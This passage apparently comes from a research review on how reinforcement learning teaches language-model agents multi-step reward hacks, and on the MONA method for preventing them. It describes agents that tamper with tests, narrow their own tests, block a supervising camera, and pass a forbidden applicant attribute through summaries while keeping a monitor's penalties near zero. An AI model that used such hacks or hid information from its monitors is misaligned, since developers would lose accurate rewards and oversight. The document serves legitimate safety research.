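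The task also lacks the main obstacle in the ten-decision task, where preparing reduces reward unless the exploit follows. Easy tests help an honest program too, so writing them increases reward even before the agent has learned to exploit them. This may be why the tests became narrower before strong hacking appeared. The result doesn't show whether training would still have led to the exploit if writing easy tests had reduced reward at first.

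### From existing habits to coordination

In the second task, the agent handles invented loan applications. In step 1 it summarises an application, and in step 2 it accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. The agent is not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor lowers the reward for step 1 if the summary refers to nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predict it only 70% of the time. The agent gets +1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

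Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit in all five runs, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents had learned to pass on the forbidden information in step 1 and use it in step 2. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, these agents' rewards fell sharply. Agents whose step 1 wasn't trained on the decision's reward scored about 0.4, and the change didn't affect their rewards.

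This could be a multi-step hack in which the two steps learned to work together. But step 1 might also have learned to influence a decision-maker that was responding as it always had. To separate these possibilities, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen copy of the original model and let it make the decisions. They call the following measure the learned decision advantage:

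(agent's reward − reward with the frozen decision-maker) / agent's reward

For example, if the agent earns 0.6 and the frozen model earns 0.54 from the same summaries, the advantage is 10%, and nearly all of the success comes from step 1. If the frozen model earns only 0.3, the advantage is 50%.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the advantage started low and rose gradually. The early strategy therefore exploited habits the decision-maker already had. Later the agent found a better strategy that only worked once step 2 had learned to use the summaries.

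A high advantage alone doesn't prove coordination. The agents that didn't hack had an advantage of about 50%, because their step 2 had learned to make better decisions. The stronger evidence is that the ordinary agents' later summaries worked less well for the frozen model, which better decisions in step 2 would not have caused.

In the loan task, the later step already responded to the preparation before training began, so step 1 could earn credit immediately. This avoided the slow start seen in the ten-decision task, where preparation brings no benefit at first. As preparation became common, step 2 had many chances to learn its part. A hack may be much easier to learn when its final step is already common than when both steps are rare.

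The original model's habits also influenced what the agents tried. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it favoured mentioning nationality. The agents still didn't mention it openly, probably because the original model tended not to.

### A hack that disappears and returns

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tracked a hack from the first training step. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could also earn the 3 points by tampering with the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

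In both models and across five random seeds, training went through three phases:

- **Up to about step 10:** The models often tampered, but their attempts usually failed.
- **Steps 10 to 25:** They mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **After about step 25:** Tampering returned in a form that worked, and soon dominated.

Comparing expected rewards explains much of this. Suppose honest attempts pass with probability h and tampering attempts with probability q, and both compile equally often. The expected reward is 0.5 + 3h for an honest attempt and 0.5 + 3q for a tampering attempt, so tampering has the higher expected reward only when q exceeds h. At first q was low and tampering declined, much as preparation does in the ten-decision task. On hard problems h also stays low, so even a moderately successful way of tampering can reverse the decline.

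Two further experiments support this explanation. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, while Llama, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase before the hack returned.

They suggest that honest attempts taught the models what kind of output passes, which then improved their tampering. But training could also have reinforced a rare successful variant that was there from the start, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

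The whole hack happened within one response, and GRPO gave every token in that response the same advantage. The study shows that a failed strategy can return once it starts to work, but it doesn't test whether credit can pass from one step of an episode to another.

### Predicting when a hack will take over

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports that, in tasks with a hidden reward for particular keywords, the frequency of a hack before training often helped predict when it would become dominant. This is what we should expect if training amplifies whatever succeeds. Training amplified even patterns that started near 0%, but more slowly.

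*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that how often a model hacks before training is not enough to predict when hacking will become common. The paper covers 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each run had one of two loopholes. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. Some models that hacked more often before training reached onset later. The same starting model could also reach onset at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem.

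The SimHack simulator tracks the probability of a correct response, a hack or anything else for each problem. At each simulated step, it draws some responses, then adjusts the probabilities for all the problems according to patterns learned from real runs. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on others.

After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, SimHack predicted the median onset for eight new training set-ups of the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. Predicting the median from five real runs of the same set-up gave an error of 23.5%, because runs varied so much.

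Starting with easy problems made hacking begin earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct responses are rarer and compete less with hacks. This agrees with Wu and Tang's results, in which problem orders that they designed by hand and chose with the simulator's help nearly doubled the average time before hacking began.

More responses per problem also made hacking start earlier. Larger groups give training more opportunities to find and reinforce a rare hack. In the ten-decision task, the starting policy has an 8% chance of completing the exploit at least once in a group of 16 episodes, and a 27% chance in a group of 64.

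Deng and colleagues studied hacks within single responses. For a two-step hack, the frequency of the complete hack would probably be an even weaker guide to its onset. An agent that prepares in 1% of episodes and exploits in half of those completes the hack in 1 episode in 200, as often as the starting policy does. But preparing already raises this agent's expected reward, so its preparation would rise from the start, while the starting policy's would first decline. Predicting the onset would require separate estimates for the two steps.

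### When training does not produce the hack

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had much more difficulty training models to hack. *Investigating reward hacking* describes its set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, ranging from trivial to difficult. The group tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, including versions where the model received feedback and tried again.

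The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. EleutherAI measured hacking by how much higher a program scored on the exploitable check than on a secure one. In its published example run, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that weak tests had missed.

Hacking rose faster only when the prompt told the models to look for exploits. That instruction changes what the models try but not how the algorithm passes reward back to earlier actions. The main obstacle was probably exploration, so a different method of credit assignment would have had few rewarded exploits to assign credit for.

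A model may be able to hack but rarely do so unless asked. EleutherAI also trained four models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

The model family can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues' Qwen3 models did learn to hack. Each of their runs had a single loophole, so every success reinforced much the same behaviour. With 26 kinds of exploit, a success with one may do little to reinforce the others. EleutherAI has since tried to remove the exploration problem directly. Before any reinforcement learning, it trained a Qwen3 model on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking, including almost 3,000 on these particular exploits, according to the model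 card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a hack is rare or practically absent. In another project, EleutherAI estimated the probability of unlikely exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that made them more likely, then correcting for the text's effect. Early in training, the method underestimated the true rates by orders of magnitude.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which exploration succeeded but the behaviour didn't last. In a third task, which they left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each could have earned more by coordinating across auctions. The agents repeatedly found ways to do this and their rewards jumped, but they eventually returned to competitive bidding. Farquhar and colleagues blame the learning set-up, in which episodes were much longer and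 both agents were changing at the same time. Long episodes make credit assignment noisier, but the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

An agent with a memory can also keep using an exploit without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on ten word games in a row, with a memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover a planted exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Their weights never changed, so no training algorithm was assigning credit. Repeated hacking by a deployed agent is therefore weak evidence about how its training distributed credit.

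### Longer chains and more reinforcement learning

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models from 2024 and 2025 on office-like computing tasks that offered shortcuts. The clearest comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised examples, used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the base model with GRPO, did so in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%).

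The two models differ in all of their later training, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to high exploit rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained partly with it, and neither used an exploit on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same shortcuts, their rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, while the rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. These increases are consistent with the training experiments, in which hacking spread when honest success was rare.

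Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven, in which later tasks depended on the results of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, became somewhat more common up to four, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. One simple explanation for the increase is that longer chains offer more opportunities for exploits, so it does not necessarily mean that long tasks encourage hacks prepared in advance. If each task had an independent 2% chance of an exploit, a chain of seven would contain at least one 13% of the time without any preparation.

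The sharp rise at five tasks has another likely cause. The fifth task in every series is the first that the benchmark checks against hidden data, so the agent can no longer verify its own work. Chain length and task type therefore change together. The benchmark records whether a run contained an exploit, but not whether training rewarded an earlier action for making it possible, so it can't distinguish between methods of credit assignment.

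### Keeping the exploit and changing the credit

To measure the effect of credit assignment, an experiment has to keep the task and the exploit fixed and change only how reward passes back to earlier actions. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) come closest to this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move around small gridworlds described in text. Each task has an observed reward, which is used to train the agent, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

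In one task, a shortcut lowers observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers hidden reward. Before training, all the models did very badly on both rewards. After training with GRPO, two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, although its training stopped before it had fully converged.

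Çağatan and Zhao then replaced GRPO with GiGPO, which credits individual steps more precisely by also comparing actions taken from the same state in different attempts. The results hardly changed. They conclude that the agents never tried the safe route, so more precise credit could not reinforce it.

Neither method uses a critic or bootstrapping, so the comparison is about how precisely full returns assign credit. The shortcut needs no preparation, which makes another task in the same paper, a boat race, more relevant. The agent is supposed to complete laps, but it can earn the same reward repeatedly by stepping onto one square, stepping back and stepping on again. Stepping back is therefore a preparatory action, though the reward comes only one step later.

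Models of every size learned this loop with GRPO. The two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. A much larger model that completed laps without this training earned an observed reward of 24, so agents that had found the loop could gain little observed reward by switching to the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao did not test GiGPO on this task, so the effect of more precise credit on the loop is unknown.

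None of these studies compares full returns with bootstrapping on the same exploit. In Farquhar and colleagues' camera gridworld, both PPO and value iteration, a bootstrapping method, learned to block the camera. But value iteration is given the rules of the environment and updates every state directly, so its success doesn't show how quickly an agent would learn the hack from experience. Researchers could make a fairer comparison on the test-writing task by training the same model with the policy's λ at 1 and again at a lower value, keeping everything else the same, and recording when the tests begin to narrow.

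## Does shortening the horizon stop the credit?

If reward from a late exploit teaches an agent to prepare for it, one remedy is to shorten the horizon so that the update for a preparatory action counts only the next few rewards. Whether this works depends on what the algorithm adds to those rewards at the cutoff.

In the ten-decision task, an algorithm that counts only the immediate reward scores preparing at −0.2 and not preparing at 0, however much the exploit earns. Suppose the algorithm instead counts the rewards from three decisions and adds a critic's estimate of the value of the state the agent has reached. If the agent always exploits and the critic is accurate, preparing scores −0.2 + 2 = 1.8 and not preparing scores 1.0, the same as over the whole episode.

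### Short episodes with a critic

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of treating a time limit on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, and every episode stopped after three steps. A Q-learning agent that treated the time limit as the end of the task always headed for the nearer reward. An agent that added its own value estimate at the time limit learned to head for the larger reward, even from squares too far away to reach it within an episode. Episodes started in random places, so some began close to the larger reward, and its value spread from there. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained the second way on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

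*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice for off-policy methods to add the estimated value of future rewards when an episode stops at a time limit, but not when it reaches a true ending. Short training episodes are therefore weak evidence that an agent can't have learned a hack that takes longer than one episode.

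Even treating every cut as an ending doesn't fully stop the credit if the algorithm uses one-step TD. Suppose training cuts the ten-decision task at random into segments of L decisions, and the agent can't tell how many remain in the segment. One transition in L then has a target without a next value, so value is multiplied by 1 − 1/L with each step back, as under a discount. The exploit's extra reward of 1 reaches decision 1 as (1 − 1/L)⁹. When L is at least 7, this exceeds the 0.2 lost by preparing, so Q-learning could learn a hack that spans ten decisions from segments of seven. Full returns over those segments would never include both the preparation and the exploit, and the value of preparing would stay at −0.2. Pardo and colleagues observed this kind of effect in their grid and point out that Monte Carlo methods don't have it.

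Some language-model training also cuts responses short. In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, each training step generates up to 8,000 tokens of a response, out of a maximum of 24,000, and updates the policy on them even if the response is unfinished. The critic learns only from the full returns of finished responses. If the exploit comes after the first 8,000 tokens, a preparation within them gets all its credit before the model has written the exploit, entirely from what the critic learned from earlier responses. The method scored 62% on AIME and cut training time by 60%, so developers have a practical reason to use it.

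### Replacing the critic's value with approval

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that stops the credit at a single step. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) gives the agent foresight through an overseer, a person or model that judges each action by how useful it seems for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

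while MONA maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action.

With a policy gradient, the change to the training code is small. The agent plays complete episodes as usual. The algorithm then splits each one into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and performs an ordinary update. In the two-step language-model experiments, the scores for the tests and the loan summaries served as approval.

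Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control under this objective. They draw the task as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and use an earlier result that an agent has an incentive to control a quantity only if a path leads from its action, through that quantity, to something it is maximising. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects every later state and reward through the next state, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, later rewards aren't part of what the action maximises, so the only such paths run through the next state to that action's own reward and approval.

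The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. The theorem also assumes that the graph has no arrow from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see how the episode turns out before approving, that arrow exists and the incentive the theorem rules out returns.

### The camera gridworld

The camera gridworld shows what happens between these two extremes. The agent has 50 steps on a 4 × 4 board with two boxes. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. To produce the approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the values of a policy that pushes in only one box, which is the intended behavior, then added random noise to imitate an imperfect overseer.

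They trained the agent with tabular value iteration. Each round of updates extends the agent's foresight by one step, so the number of rounds set the horizon, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). With exact approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box, and blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, agents with short horizons often failed at the task, agents with somewhat longer horizons did what the designers wanted, and agents with the longest horizons hacked. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

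The safe range exists because blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes more steps than pushing in one. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon could be without hacking. Larger boards lengthened both the intended solution and the hack, but the pattern stayed the same. In practice, designers don't know how long the shortest hack is, so they can't determine a safe horizon this way.

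Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval. This fits the method's design, in which the short horizon prevents the hack and the approval makes the agent competent.

A longer horizon can also make an agent earn less. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. When the horizon is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can still affect an action indirectly, because they change how the agent behaves later and some of that behaviour falls within the action's horizon.

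Value iteration doesn't have to explore, so the version trained with PPO is closer to how agents usually learn. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the published results of those runs. Ordinary PPO ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. Heath reran the value iteration but took the PPO figures from the original data, so those figures aren't an independent replication.

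MONA might have succeeded only because its agents rarely tried the hack. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started PPO from a policy that always hacked. Under MONA, the policy unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. All three runs gave similar results, which is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent explores.

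Heath also replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers that estimate how likely an action is to belong to intended or hacking behaviour. The best of these agents never hacked but did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that mostly fails at the task has little chance to hack, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

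### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer who finds it hard to judge an action could let a fixed model finish the task from there and use the result as approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. A frozen copy of the original model made each decision from the agent's summary, and the reward for that decision served as the summary's approval. Hacking returned, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. The agent learned to write more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, and the frozen model decided in line with their tone.

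Freezing the decision-maker removes the agent's incentive to coordinate with its later self, but the agent can still learn to steer the frozen model. In the ten-decision task, the score for preparing then depends on how often the model that finishes the episode uses the exploit.

| Source of approval at decision 1 | Preparing | Not preparing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
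| Overseer who expects an honest finish | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Rollouts of the frozen starting policy | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Rollouts of a frozen policy that exploits half the time | 1.3 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Rollouts of the agent itself, once it always exploits | 1.8 | 1.0 | +0.8 |

A frozen model that seldom exploits gives some protection, but less if developers regularly replace the model with a newer copy of the agent. The exploit takes only one step, so MONA still reinforces it at decision 10. Once the newest copy exploits in more than 20% of prepared episodes, its rollouts favour preparing.

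Averaging the outcomes of rollouts estimates a value from full returns, whatever the result is called. Many methods for giving language models feedback on each step do this. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025), for example, scores a group of an agent's actions by running a fixed reference policy from the point where they end and averaging the final rewards. *ProAct* (2026) trains language-model agents with a "Monte-Carlo Critic". VinePPO and ProbePO, discussed earlier, also sample continuations to value intermediate steps. These scores include the exploit's reward whenever a rollout reaches it, even though they look like judgements of the process. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out step rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes" as a source of approval.

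The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that such estimates can undervalue steps that could have led to a correct answer. This would delay learning a hack, but it would delay learning any legitimate plan that the rollout policy seldom completes just as much.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval, from an overseer who predicts how they would finish the task themselves to one who watches the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Between these extremes, an accurate prediction can lead the overseer to approve a hack. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a loan summary would do, traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals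 the exact value of the next state under the best policy for the observed reward, MONA learns a policy that is optimal for that reward. They offer this as proof that MONA can perform well, but when the reward is flawed, the optimal policy may be the hack.

### Credit from habit and selection

An agent can also learn to give up current reward for later reward when its discount is zero and there is no approval. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a repeated game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 but raises the next one by 1. An agent that counts only immediate reward should never cooperate, and agents trained with plain REINFORCE rarely did. With Q-learning, three of five runs kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

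The Q-learning agent couldn't observe its previous action, but it usually repeated it. It therefore usually received 0 for cooperating after it had cooperated, and −0.5 for defecting after it had defected. This made cooperating appear to give the higher immediate reward, although defecting would have given a higher reward after either action. A preparation whose effects outlast the episode, such as a changed file in a shared system, might gain credit in the same way. An agent that usually prepares would usually start in an already prepared system. If it couldn't observe this, it might attribute the higher immediate reward to preparing again.

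Selection between agents had a similar effect. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of short-sighted agents and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups often learned to cooperate, because agents that had invested earlier were doing better when the agents were compared. Moving the agents between copies of the environment largely prevented this in the simple tests, but not in a simulated news recommender. Developers who train several agents with MONA and keep the one with the highest total reward would apply the same kind of selection, though over far fewer rounds.

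### Costs and objections

MONA discards credit for good plans along with credit for hacks. If honest preparation reduced reward by 0.2 now and added 1 later, the agent would learn it only if the overseer's approval for it were at least 0.2 higher than for the alternative. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players first thought was a mistake and which an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned. MONA can still do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the agent gets at least as much observed reward as the expert. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' hacks.

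MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the test-writing task, some agents wrote programs that checked for each test's input and returned the expected output. A length penalty, not MONA, kept this from increasing their reward. Developers can make steps smaller so that less can go wrong within each one, but very small steps leave more of the planning to the overseer.

MONA offers limited protection in the ten-decision task because the exploit takes a single step, which MONA can still reinforce. If the overseer approves equally of all available actions, the earlier policy-gradient calculation applies. Preparing falls from 5% to 0.4% of episodes by the time the agent exploits in half of the prepared ones, so the hack nearly disappears. But if preparing also earned the same immediate reward as the alternatives, MONA's objective would make it neither more nor less likely. Preparing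 would stay near 5% while the agent learned to exploit whenever it had prepared, and the complete hack would rise from 0.5% to about 5% of episodes. To prevent this, the overseer has to disapprove either of the exploit itself or of preparing, which requires some idea of why preparing is harmful.

An agent can also take preparatory actions for reasons other than the reward they lead to. It may take them because text it learned from contains similar plans, or because each step looks sensible to the overseer and the steps together happen to make an exploit possible. Farquhar and colleagues also take seriously Richard Ngo's objection to short-sighted training, that an agent might have long-term goals of its own and act now to commit its later behaviour to them. MONA does not reward this, but an agent that had acquired such goals elsewhere could keep acting on them wherever the overseer saw nothing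 wrong.
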